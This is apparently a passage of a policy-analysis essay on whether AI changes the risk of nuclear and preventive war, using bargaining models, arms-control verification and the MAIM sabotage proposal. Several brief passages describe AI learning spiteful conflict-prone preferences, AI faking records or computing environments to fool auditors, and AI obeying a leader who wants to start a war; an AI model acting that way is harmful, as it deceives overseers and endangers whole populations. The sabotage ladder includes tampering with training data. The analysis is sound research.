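Thirty years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Castro told a conference in Havana that he would have agreed to the use of nuclear weapons and had expected Cuba to "disappear". Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during the crisis, recalls this in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002).

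Castro's letter is better evidence for the danger of expecting an attack than for an empty bargaining range. He said he had been certain that an invasion would lead to nuclear war. On that assumption, Cuba was doomed once the invasion began and firing first would not have made its fate any worse, so the letter need not show that he preferred annihilation to defeat. He also had terms for a settlement. On 28 October he agreed to have Cuban anti-aircraft batteries hold their fire while the superpowers negotiated, and he was willing to accept Brazilian mediation if the United States met five demands, including that it give up its base at Guantánamo.

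Khrushchev could overrule Castro because the weapons were Soviet. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported no indication that Castro would have controlled the short-range nuclear weapons on the island, whose use was up to the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev. It was lucky that the decision wasn't Castro's, but it meant that Pliyev's preferences mattered too. McNamara says that a Soviet officer in Cuba authorised the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane on 27 October, against Khrushchev's orders. A deal that satisfies every head of government may therefore still leave out somebody who can start a war.

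Subordinates can also prevent disasters. By his own account, Speer had explosives dropped down mines in the Ruhr and supplied important plants with machine pistols so that they could be defended against demolition. He regained control of the destruction programme at the end of March and used it to protect industry, though retreating troops kept blowing up bridges. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* quotes the historian Ian Kershaw's view that the failure to carry out the order was the first obvious sign of Hitler's waning authority.

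Destroying a country's industry takes thousands of people, any of whom can delay it. Launching missiles takes far fewer people, and a leader who replaced some of those people with AI that does whatever its user intends would have fewer left to persuade. An ethically aligned AI might refuse, but the hopeful argument is meant to hold without assuming that AI is ethically aligned.

Training could also give an AI conflict-prone preferences that its user doesn't have. Clifton and colleagues point out that if developers select the systems that do best *relative to* their opponents, they reward systems for sacrificing their own results to damage an opponent's. An AI that learns its user's preferences from behaviour could also mistake the user's biases for preferences. Human negotiators often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. An AI that mistook this assumption for spite would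 reject deals that hurt nobody and that its user would gladly have signed.

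## Hidden information, bluffing and what AI could verify

In most conflicts there is some deal that both sides would prefer to nuclear war. Premise 2 is about why they might fail to reach it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni list three causes of conflict between rational agents whose preferences leave room for a deal: private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents* explains these in everyday terms. Inability to commit means I can't make my cooperation depend on yours. Miscoordination means we are both willing to settle but act on different expectations of what the settlement will be. Private information causes conflict when my uncertainty about you makes it irrational for me to cooperate, and you can't or won't clear it up.

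AI looks most useful against private information, because the remedy seems to be finding things out.

### Why talk is not enough

Suppose A and B both claim a province. A makes one offer of a share to B, which either accepts it or goes to war. Both know that B would win a war 70 percent of the time and that war would cost A 0.1 of the province's value, so war is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A. Only B knows its own cost. If that cost is 0.4, B is soft. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 to B, and it accepts any share of at least 0.3. If the cost is 0.1, B is resolute. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to B, and it fights if offered less than that.

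A can offer 0.6, which B will accept either way, and keep 0.4. Or it can offer 0.3, which leaves it with 0.7 if B is soft and a war if B is resolute. If r is the chance that B is resolute, the low offer is better for A when

0.7(1 − r) + 0.2r > 0.4,

which means r is below 60 percent. If A thinks r is 30 percent, it makes the low offer and runs a 30 percent risk of war. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off: a more generous offer is likelier to avert war but leaves less for the side that makes it. A can end up in a war this way without having made any mistake.

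A learns nothing if B just says which type it is, because B will claim to be resolute either way. A soft B gets 0.3 if it is honest and 0.6 if A believes it is resolute. Fearon proves more generally that if making an announcement doesn't itself lower B's payoff, then unless A picks its demands at random, A will demand the same thing whatever B announces. The risk of war will then be the same as if B had said nothing.

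In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but would have had reason to say the same if it were bluffing, and the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon describes how Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, who didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, concealed the strength of German support for Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

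Actions such as mobilising troops can be more convincing than words if a bluffer wouldn't want to take them. Actions that create a risk of war are especially informative, because a resolute state fears that risk less than a bluffer does. Unfortunately, this means that sending the signal can itself make war more likely. Other signals are easy to fake. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* repeats a story that the Soviet Union had the same fighter planes circle back over its military parades to make the fleet look larger.

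Bargaining models with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer often overstate the risk of war. In *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) let the two sides exchange offers and counter-offers. As long as the dissatisfied state isn't too impatient, there are equilibria in which the sides reach a peaceful deal despite hidden information. The one-offer model is therefore a better guide to a crisis with a deadline than to a dispute that can last for years.

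### When the war could be nuclear

If A's cost of war rises from 0.1 to 5.3, war is worth −5 to A, and the low offer is better only if r is below 0.3/5.7, or about 5 percent. A cost of 5.3 is roughly what A should expect if the war has a 10 percent chance of becoming a nuclear exchange in which A would lose fifty provinces. If the cost is ten times higher, at 53, r has to be below about 0.6 percent.

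Nuclear costs therefore lower the chance of war that A will accept, but not to zero. That chance falls in proportion to the increase in A's loss from war, so the expected loss A will accept stays the same. At each of these thresholds, the chance of war multiplied by A's loss from it is 0.3, which is the amount A hopes to save by making the low offer.

To be resolute here, B's leader would have to expect to escape most of the harm from a nuclear war. Few leaders expect this, but A can't identify those who do by asking them.

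### Better estimates can make war more likely

AI could help A estimate B's strength and resolve without B's cooperation. Some disagreements about who would win a war have little to do with secrets, however. Fearon notes that military analysts can reach different conclusions even with the same facts, because war is so complicated. If both governments had AI that handled this complexity well, their estimates should move closer together, and both would see a wider range of possible deals.

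Guessing at a secret is riskier. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is resolute, and then gets an AI that classifies B as soft or resolute and is right 90 percent of the time. The chance of war is:

| A's value for war | No AI | AI that is right 90% of the time | AI that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| −5 | 0% | 3% | 0% |

In the case of the less destructive war, the AI cuts the risk of war by 90%. A now makes the low offer only when the AI classifies B as soft, so war happens only when the AI mistakes a resolute B for a soft one.

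When the war could turn nuclear, the AI raises the risk from zero to 3 percent. Without the AI, A would never make the low offer, because the 30 percent chance that B is resolute is far above the 5 percent threshold. When the AI classifies B as soft, that chance falls to about 4.5 percent, and A makes the offer. An AI that was right only 80 percent of the time would be safer, because A wouldn't trust it enough to make the low offer.

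I chose these numbers to put A close to the threshold, and with others the AI would make no difference.

The general danger is that A was being careful because it didn't know, and a fairly good estimate can lead A to stop being careful even though the estimate could still be wrong.

### What a mediator can do with secrets

*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) describes a near-consensus among scholars that private information can cause war and that mediation helps by making miscalculation less likely. Its example is the American official Robert Gates, who visited Pakistan and India to mediate during their 1990 crisis over Kashmir.

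AI mediators might do this faster and more discreetly. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a possible setup in which each side has its own AI delegate and a neutral AI mediates between them.

But a mediator that hears only claims has the same problem as A. To guarantee peace, it must give 0.6 to any B that claims to be resolute, so a soft B makes the claim too, and A always gets 0.4. In the cheap war, with r at 30 percent, A's gamble is worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55, so A would rather do without the mediator. Forethought accepts that, because of impossibility theorems, any mediator that makes many good deals possible will sometimes give the parties a reason to misrepresent their positions. Good design can reduce the gain from lying, or make it harder for the parties to tell when lying would help them, but to do better than that the mediator needs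 evidence for their claims.

### Proof, and where it fails

Suppose B can prove its cost of war for free. A resolute B will do so, since that gets it 0.6 without a fight. If B offers no proof, A can then infer that it is soft. With many types of B, the toughest proves its type first, then the toughest of those remaining has a reason to do the same, and so on until only the softest is silent. Economists call this unravelling. The possibility of proof can therefore be enough to reveal B's cost of war, whatever its type.

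A soft B may be worse off as a result. In the potentially nuclear dispute, A would have offered 0.6 to everyone, but once a resolute B can prove its resolve, a soft B gets only 0.3. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds something similar in a general model, where the side with the evidence does worse in some equilibria than if it had no way to disclose it. Some states would therefore have good reason to oppose better inspection technology. In this dispute the technology also wouldn't prevent a war, because A's offer of 0.6 would already have avoided one.

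Unravelling can fail if proof is expensive, if A isn't sure that B can provide it, or if the evidence reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of the last problem. B's army is either strong or weak, and B also has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain from a sneak attack on the weak point but would lose more from attacking the wrong place, so it doesn't attack while both places are equally likely. Inspectors who came to assess B's army would also discover the weak point.

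Suppose war is worth 0.6 to a strong B, and an attack on the weak point would reduce its payoff by 0.25. If B lets the inspectors in and gets a settlement of 0.6, it ends up with 0.35 after the attack. So B keeps the inspectors out, and if A thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, A makes a low offer and B fights.

Japan had a similar problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win a war and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had even odds if it attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan was willing to compromise and might have shared what it knew if that could have changed Russian minds. But Russia had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of the Japanese army, and revealing its war plan would have reduced Japan's chance of winning.

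### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that two sides, A and B, each disclose their secrets only on certain conditions. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other's device before disclosing or doing anything. B's device might reveal B's strength and weak point only if A's device is bound to disclose A's secrets, offer the agreed settlement and not exploit the weak point. Otherwise, B's device reveals nothing and punishes A.

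They prove that with such devices there is always an efficient equilibrium, meaning one whose outcome can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what it could secure when the others punish it as harshly as they can without revealing their secrets to it. Unlike an ordinary mediator, the devices don't also have to make sure that nobody gains by lying, because they act on facts that the parties have verifiably disclosed.

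In the less destructive war, the devices could give B 0.33 if it turns out to be soft and 0.62 if it turns out to be resolute. With r at 30 percent, A expects about 0.58, compared with 0.55 from gambling. B also does better than before, whichever type it is, and there is no war. The proof allows the devices to threaten the worst punishment available, which would be alarming for nuclear states to automate, but in this example threatening to return to ordinary bargaining would be enough.

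The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Neither side can fake a disclosure.
- The devices' commitments are binding, and each device can condition on the other.
- Both sides start with the same view of how likely each type is.
- They share a source of randomness that both trust.

It also shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. There may be many such equilibria, and two sides that build devices for different ones could still end up in conflict.

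In the simplest version, a device cooperates only with the exact devices it expects, so even a harmless difference in the code would lead to punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that simulates the other side's program and cooperates if that program would. To stop the programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small chance, ε, of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally. A cheat can exploit this, but if ε is 1 percent, it gains at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

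The two authors acknowledge that no government or AI system today has the transparency and commitment ability this requires. One problem is proving that the code you have shared is the code that controls your behaviour. Another is that the code may reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. The authors suggest putting copies of both AIs in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but send out only agreed information. If a copy tries to send anything else, the box deletes its contents. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical.

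An AI's code might reveal its willingness to fight, but the presidents of nuclear states have no code to inspect, and they may not know what they would do until the moment comes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that AI lie detection could make states more confident that leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign. That might help with intentions a leader already has, if the leader agrees to be tested.

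### Counting missiles and keeping secrets

Military strength is easier to verify than resolve is. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but Russia stopped taking part in some of the verification in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025) proposes replacing on-site inspections, which Russia is unwilling to allow, with satellites. One side could choose a missile silo and ask the other to open its door as a satellite passes over. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and algorithms can use radar images to count and classify aircraft, including nuclear bombers, and to detect whether the aircraft have moved.

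Some of this works even without cooperation. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation, the US government was still highly confident that Russia hadn't gone far over the treaty's limits. But the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that satellites can't tell a real warhead from a decoy, and without cooperation they give less confidence than inspectors on the ground.

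Forethought imagines an AI auditor that checks facts satellites can't see. A and B hire it together and agree on the questions it will answer. It goes through all of B's data, asks for anything important that seems to be missing, and reports its answers and how satisfied it is that B gave it proper access. B's data is then deleted from the auditor's servers. Forethought considers this technologically difficult because the most useful versions may need extremely high reliability.

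Such an auditor would address a problem that has blocked many agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that a deal needs enough monitoring to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that it threatens the other's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. Suppose a deal would save B 0.1 in military spending, but inspections good enough for A would reveal targets, a loss to B of 0.15. B would refuse even if it did not intend to cheat. If an AI auditor still satisfied A but leaked only a fifth as much, B's loss would fall to 0.03 and it would accept.

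Iraq is their most striking case. They argue that it obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war.

The problem is especially serious for nuclear forces that depend on being hard to find. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a state that wants to show its bases hold no banned weapons has to reveal where the bases are, which makes them possible targets. Similarly, an inspection system that counted B's mobile missiles by locating every one would give A a target list.

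Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better AI will simply make this trade-off easier. The AI that checks B's compliance can also infer other things from the same data, and B has to worry about what a future AI will infer from data that A has stored. B therefore shares less, which leaves A less certain and more likely to ask for intrusive access. Daley wants monitoring that uses technical means to separate the agreed fact from everything else and lets the inspected side check what the monitors collected. He says it is still "conjecture" that such monitoring of AI computing could work against a hostile state.

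Technical methods also can't determine how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

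### AI is harder to inspect than missiles

In the winner-takes-all race from the LessWrong exchange, the most important secret is how capable each side's AI is. A satellite can find a data centre and help analysts estimate its computing capacity, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that the algorithms running inside are far harder to identify from a distance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while there are no comparable methods for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they happen.

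States could still monitor the computing power used to train AI, because large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity. But Daley points out that better algorithms can get more capability out of a permitted run, and that letting a model reason for longer can add capabilities without a new training run, so a state could keep to the agreed limit and still surprise its rival with more capable AI.

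AI will also help states cheat. B could use it to fill its records with false entries that are consistent with one another, or to build a fake computing environment for the auditor to inspect. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect whether their environment is real. Nobody knows whether improvements in AI will help the deceiver or the inspector more. The inspector's best hope is probably to rely on things that are expensive to fake, such as submarines and power stations, but those reveal relatively little about software.

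### When the truth makes things worse

Even perfect information can lead to war. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the top official at the Foreign Office, was unsure whether this was the first step in an expansion eastwards. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy Hitler. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it couldn't satisfy him with any concessions it was willing to make. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way of accommodating him.

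If an AI had revealed Hitler's aims in 1938, Britain might have avoided some useless concessions, but the war would probably have started sooner. Powell attributes such wars to commitment problems, not to the lack of a deal.

The same could happen with AI. If A's inspectors discover that B is a year away from a decisive strategic advantage, A will no longer underestimate B, but it will have a reason to attack before B gets that advantage.

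## Fast shifts in power and the motive for preventive war

Suppose A's inspectors are right and B will be much stronger within a year. Both sides would still prefer some deal to war, because war destroys something. But A needs a deal that B will honour even after B is strong enough to demand better terms, and B has no way to bind its future government. A can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

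This is the commitment problem behind preventive war. It can arise even if nobody is mistaken, spiteful or badly informed, so a better negotiator can do less to solve it.

### Promises a rising state can't keep

Suppose states A and B dispute a province worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 30 percent chance from next year on. War permanently destroys a tenth of the province's value, and the winner keeps the rest. If they fight now, A can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 a year, and B can expect 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Both would prefer a permanent split that gives A 0.75 and B 0.25.

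Next year, though, B could expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 a year from fighting, so it will no longer accept 0.25. That leaves A with at most 0.37. B can offer A the whole province this year, but one good year doesn't make up for losing about half of what A could have had in every later year. So A fights, unless it barely cares about the future.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Let δ be the weight that both sides put on next year relative to this year, and let V be today's value of everything there is to divide, now and in future. M_A(t) and M_B(t) are what A and B could each secure by fighting in year t. Since B will be able to secure M_B(t + 1) next year, it can't credibly promise to leave A more than V − M_B(t + 1) from then on. The most B can offer A today is therefore all of this year's benefits plus that future amount, discounted:

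1 + δ[V − M_B(t + 1)].

A fights if M_A(t) is larger than this. Because V = 1 + δV, the condition for war can also be written as

δM_B(t + 1) − M_B(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side measures how much B's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, or what remains after each party has received as much as it could get by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

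The condition becomes much simpler if both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. Let Δ be the rise in B's chance of winning and d the share of the benefits that war destroys. A then fights if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, a rise of a little over 0.11 in B's chance of winning is enough to cause a war. If war destroys 40 percent, the rise has to be about 0.67, which is possible only if B starts with less than a one in three chance. If war destroys half or more, no rise is large enough, because B's chance would have to rise by more than 1.

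In this model, it is never worth it for state A to start an all-out nuclear war to stop the rise of its rival B, because the war would surely destroy more than half of what the two states have to divide. Even if B were certain to win a later war, it would end up with less than half of the original benefits, so it would accept a peaceful settlement that gave it less than half. A would then keep more than half, which is more than it could get by fighting now, even if it were certain to win.

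The speed of the rise matters too. In the earlier example, war destroys a tenth. Assuming each side also values every year 10 percent less than the year before, A fights if B's chance of winning rises from 20 to 70 percent in a single year. If the same rise takes ten years in equal steps, A does better by letting it happen, because it can keep the province for the first few years, which are the years it values most.

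### How the motive comes back

Powell uses the same level of damage, d, for a war now and a war later. If the damage would differ between the two wars, the protection can fail. In the table below, A would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war today, B would be certain to win one later, and both sides are very patient.

| Share destroyed by war now | Share destroyed by war later | A's share if it fights now | A's share if it waits |
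|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

When both wars are very destructive, A waits. When A thinks it can stop B's rise without much destruction, perhaps through sabotage or a limited strike, it attacks. It also attacks in the last row, where fighting now is still very destructive but B will later be able to win without suffering any damage. This is roughly what a decisive strategic advantage would mean. B would then have no reason to leave A anything, so A prefers even a ruinous war to waiting.

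The last row still assumes that war destroys less than everything at stake. If a nuclear exchange would harm A by more than the stakes are worth, A would again rather give up everything than fight, provided that defeat is worth zero, as it is in Powell's model. A leader who expects the rival to abolish their state may value defeat far below zero.

As with limited nuclear use, a leader will accept more risk when the alternative to fighting is worse. Suppose A's leader values the present peace at 0, domination by B at −500 and nuclear war at −1,000, and B is certain to dominate A if nothing stops its rise. If a strike would either stop B, start a nuclear war or change nothing, it is worthwhile to the leader whenever it is more likely to stop B than to start the war.

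Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have tempted people who were not especially warlike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and how the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and the United States lived with two nuclear-armed rivals, though neither ever had the power to dictate terms to it.

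Peace can look worse than war even when no rival is rising. Powell describes a state that can deter its rival but finds deterrence too expensive to keep up for ever. Suppose a state has half of the benefits and spends 0.2 a year on deterrence, which leaves it with 0.3. If it has an even chance of winning a war that destroys 30 percent, and victory would make the spending unnecessary, war is worth 0.35. President Eisenhower raised a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the country would have to consider whether it owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment it could choose. Leaders in an endless AI arms race could face the same choice, even if neither side ever pulled ahead.

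### Fighting in the laboratory

It is hard to show from history that commitment problems cause wars, because real crises also involve private information, mistakes and domestic politics. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2017) used laboratory experiments to separate the effect of the commitment problem from that of private information. The commitment problem made conflict much more frequent, but when power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference.

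Quek compared the experimental result with Japan's decision-making on the eve of the Pacific War to check whether it held outside the laboratory. One historical case can't establish much, and no experiment can make participants feel what it is like to risk a nuclear war. The experiments could also have been too small for a real difference to reach statistical significance. Still, the finding weakens the hope that AI will prevent wars by uncovering secrets.

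### Why AI could shift power so quickly

The usual causes of shifting power, such as economic growth, take decades. Some people expect AI to shift power much faster. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. In the example above, A could live with the slower rise but would fight to stop the faster one.

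Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military lead that could follow. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways, for example by destroying their infrastructure with cyberattacks, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that ability, so only this kind of lead would let the leader fight a later war with little damage to itself, as in the last row of the table.

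*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to get the outcomes it prefers across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this will be possible. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and they think that fear of being trampled could tempt a government into preventive conflict even if it remained very uncertain whether the advantage was technically possible.

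The leading state could promise not to trample anyone. Patell and Guest describe two problems with believing it. Powerful AI might make the state so rich and secure that penalties which look large today would mean nothing to it later. A treaty that fines B a trillion dollars for breaking its word won't restrain a B whose economy has grown a hundredfold. The people in charge may also change, or change their minds, once domination is within reach. So A could be quite sure that B's present leaders mean well and still be afraid of B. (They think restraint might be made credible with enough policy effort and some technical breakthroughs, and that it is easier when the rival isn't certain of being trampled.)

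The motive for preventive war depends heavily on how big the gap between the rivals becomes. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. A country would not gain supremacy merely by reaching superintelligence a week before its rival. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would be unlikely to lose its position.

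Dividing the inputs to AI between rivals could also change the balance of power. Powell discusses disputes over things that are themselves sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights, where each concession makes the other side stronger and able to ask for more. This needn't lead to war if each concession makes the rival only slightly stronger, because one side can then keep conceding without ever preferring to fight. War becomes likely when a single concession causes a jump in the rival's strength, and Powell finds that the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), the same threshold as before. Computer chips seem possible to share out gradually, but if one more shipment were enough to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, that shipment would cause a sudden jump in the recipient's strength.

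### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to prevent such a shift by deterring states from attempting it. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position by default.

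Their escalation ladder starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with training data or hackers spoil a training run. Training runs are unpredictable enough that the victim might not notice the interference. The third step is open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, followed by physical attacks on the same facilities and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

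They think the attacker has a large advantage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A rival could also attack during construction.

In Powell's terms, MAIM prevents a preventive war by stopping the shift in power that would motivate it. It doesn't rely on B keeping a promise later, because A acts while it still can, and it doesn't require the two sides to like or trust each other. This makes it attractive in the situation where ordinary bargaining fails.

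However, the threat of sabotage is believable because sabotage destroys little, and this also makes it dangerous. If sabotage destroys only 2 percent of what is at stake, a rise of about 0.02 in the rival's chance of winning is enough to justify it. A would then have a reason to sabotage ordinary commercial AI projects, and B would have a reason to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues are aware of this risk. They want inspections to help states tell threatening projects from harmless ones, agreement between states on what each rung of the ladder means, and data centres built far from cities.

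Sabotage may not solve A's problem for long, either. In the simple model, fighting settles the outcome permanently, but a cyberattack that sets B back by six months only delays it. A would have to attack repeatedly, each time with some risk of escalation. If each attack had a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance after twenty attacks would be about 18 percent.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The two countries would get the most economic growth if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates, so both sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. This is much less reassuring than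 MAIM, because the sabotage actually happens. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that build up for everybody, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. As with any such model, the result depends heavily on the chosen payoffs.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prepare for whatever course AI takes instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They recommend making the US AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter AI-enabled weapons.

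The main conflict between the two camps is over resilience. Dispersed and hardened data centres give a rival less reason to attempt a preventive attack, because it is less likely to work. But MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, and its proponents fear that even a rumour of hardening could convince a rival that its opponent is preparing a bid for dominance. Which camp is right depends largely on whether anyone would make that bid. If no one would, resilience removes a temptation to attack. If someone would, resilience rules out smaller attacks and leaves the rival to choose between a much larger one and submission.

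### Reasons to expect no war

Burdette and Demelash (2025) are far less worried. In their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they examine three scenarios for preventive war and conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. They reach the same conclusion in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

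Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, that the RAND analysis depends on four variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what losses those measures would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. War becomes likely only when all four favor it. Leaders have to believe that AGI will give whoever gets it first a sudden, lasting and decisive advantage, that force can stop this, and that using force won't lead to a general war that would be just as bad for them.

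A state could easily lack any one of these beliefs. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the state that is behind has time to catch up. Even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and production before an army can use them. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so the obvious targets are in countries that could retaliate with them.

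Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war, if one happened, would more probably be an attempt to *preserve* a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is almost the reverse of the LessWrong commenter's scenario, in which a state fires because it is losing. Powell's condition may explain why the leading state would be more likely to attack. A state that already has AGI would know what it stood to lose if its rival caught up, and might have new weapons that let it attack with few losses. A state that was behind would be attacking from weakness to prevent something that might never happen. So the leading state may ask its AI to help start the war, and an AI that does what its user wants would help.

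Fearon doubts that the shift in power would be large in the first place. In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to end nuclear-armed states' ability to destroy an attacker's cities. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, and its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion. A country that used AGI to become vastly richer than its rivals would face the same limit. Fearon concludes that the chance of one state gaining a sudden decisive lead isn't high enough to justify preventive attacks or an intense arms race. (Whether AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces is the main technical question here.)

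He also thinks that fear of unlimited AI powers would justify too much. If AGI might be capable of anything physics allows, the only rational response would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, including at home, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a fair objection to some of the more speculative scenarios, but a leader could fear a few specific capabilities without believing in all of them.

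Fearon's argument is about what AGI could do, but leaders will act on what they *think* it could do, a difference Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection. Even if a disarming first strike were impossible, the fear that a rival would soon be capable of one could motivate an attack.

Uncertainty can restrain leaders as well as frighten them. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading state is on course to get it, or that it would use it to dominate others. Suppose A's leader thinks these have chances of 30, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming the one before. The chance of being dominated is then 6 percent. If being dominated is worth −500 and nuclear war −1,000, as before, waiting is worth −30 on average. For a strike to be better than waiting, it has to be about 32 times as likely to stop B as to start a nuclear war. When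 domination was certain, a strike only had to be more likely to stop B than to start a nuclear war.

The motive for preventive war could grow quickly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over an activity that looks harmless, and think politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be a likely starting point for such a conflict.

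Peace is not very secure if it depends on leaders doubting how powerful AI will become. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that at least one leader already takes the stakes seriously. Clark sees a trap for people who advise governments, because the better leaders understand how powerful AI may become, the more reason they may have to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same point to argue against racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then America's reasons to race are also reasons for its rivals to stop it by force. Someone who thinks China would accept losing such a race needs to explain why America couldn't accept it too.

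### Bargaining over the speed of the rise

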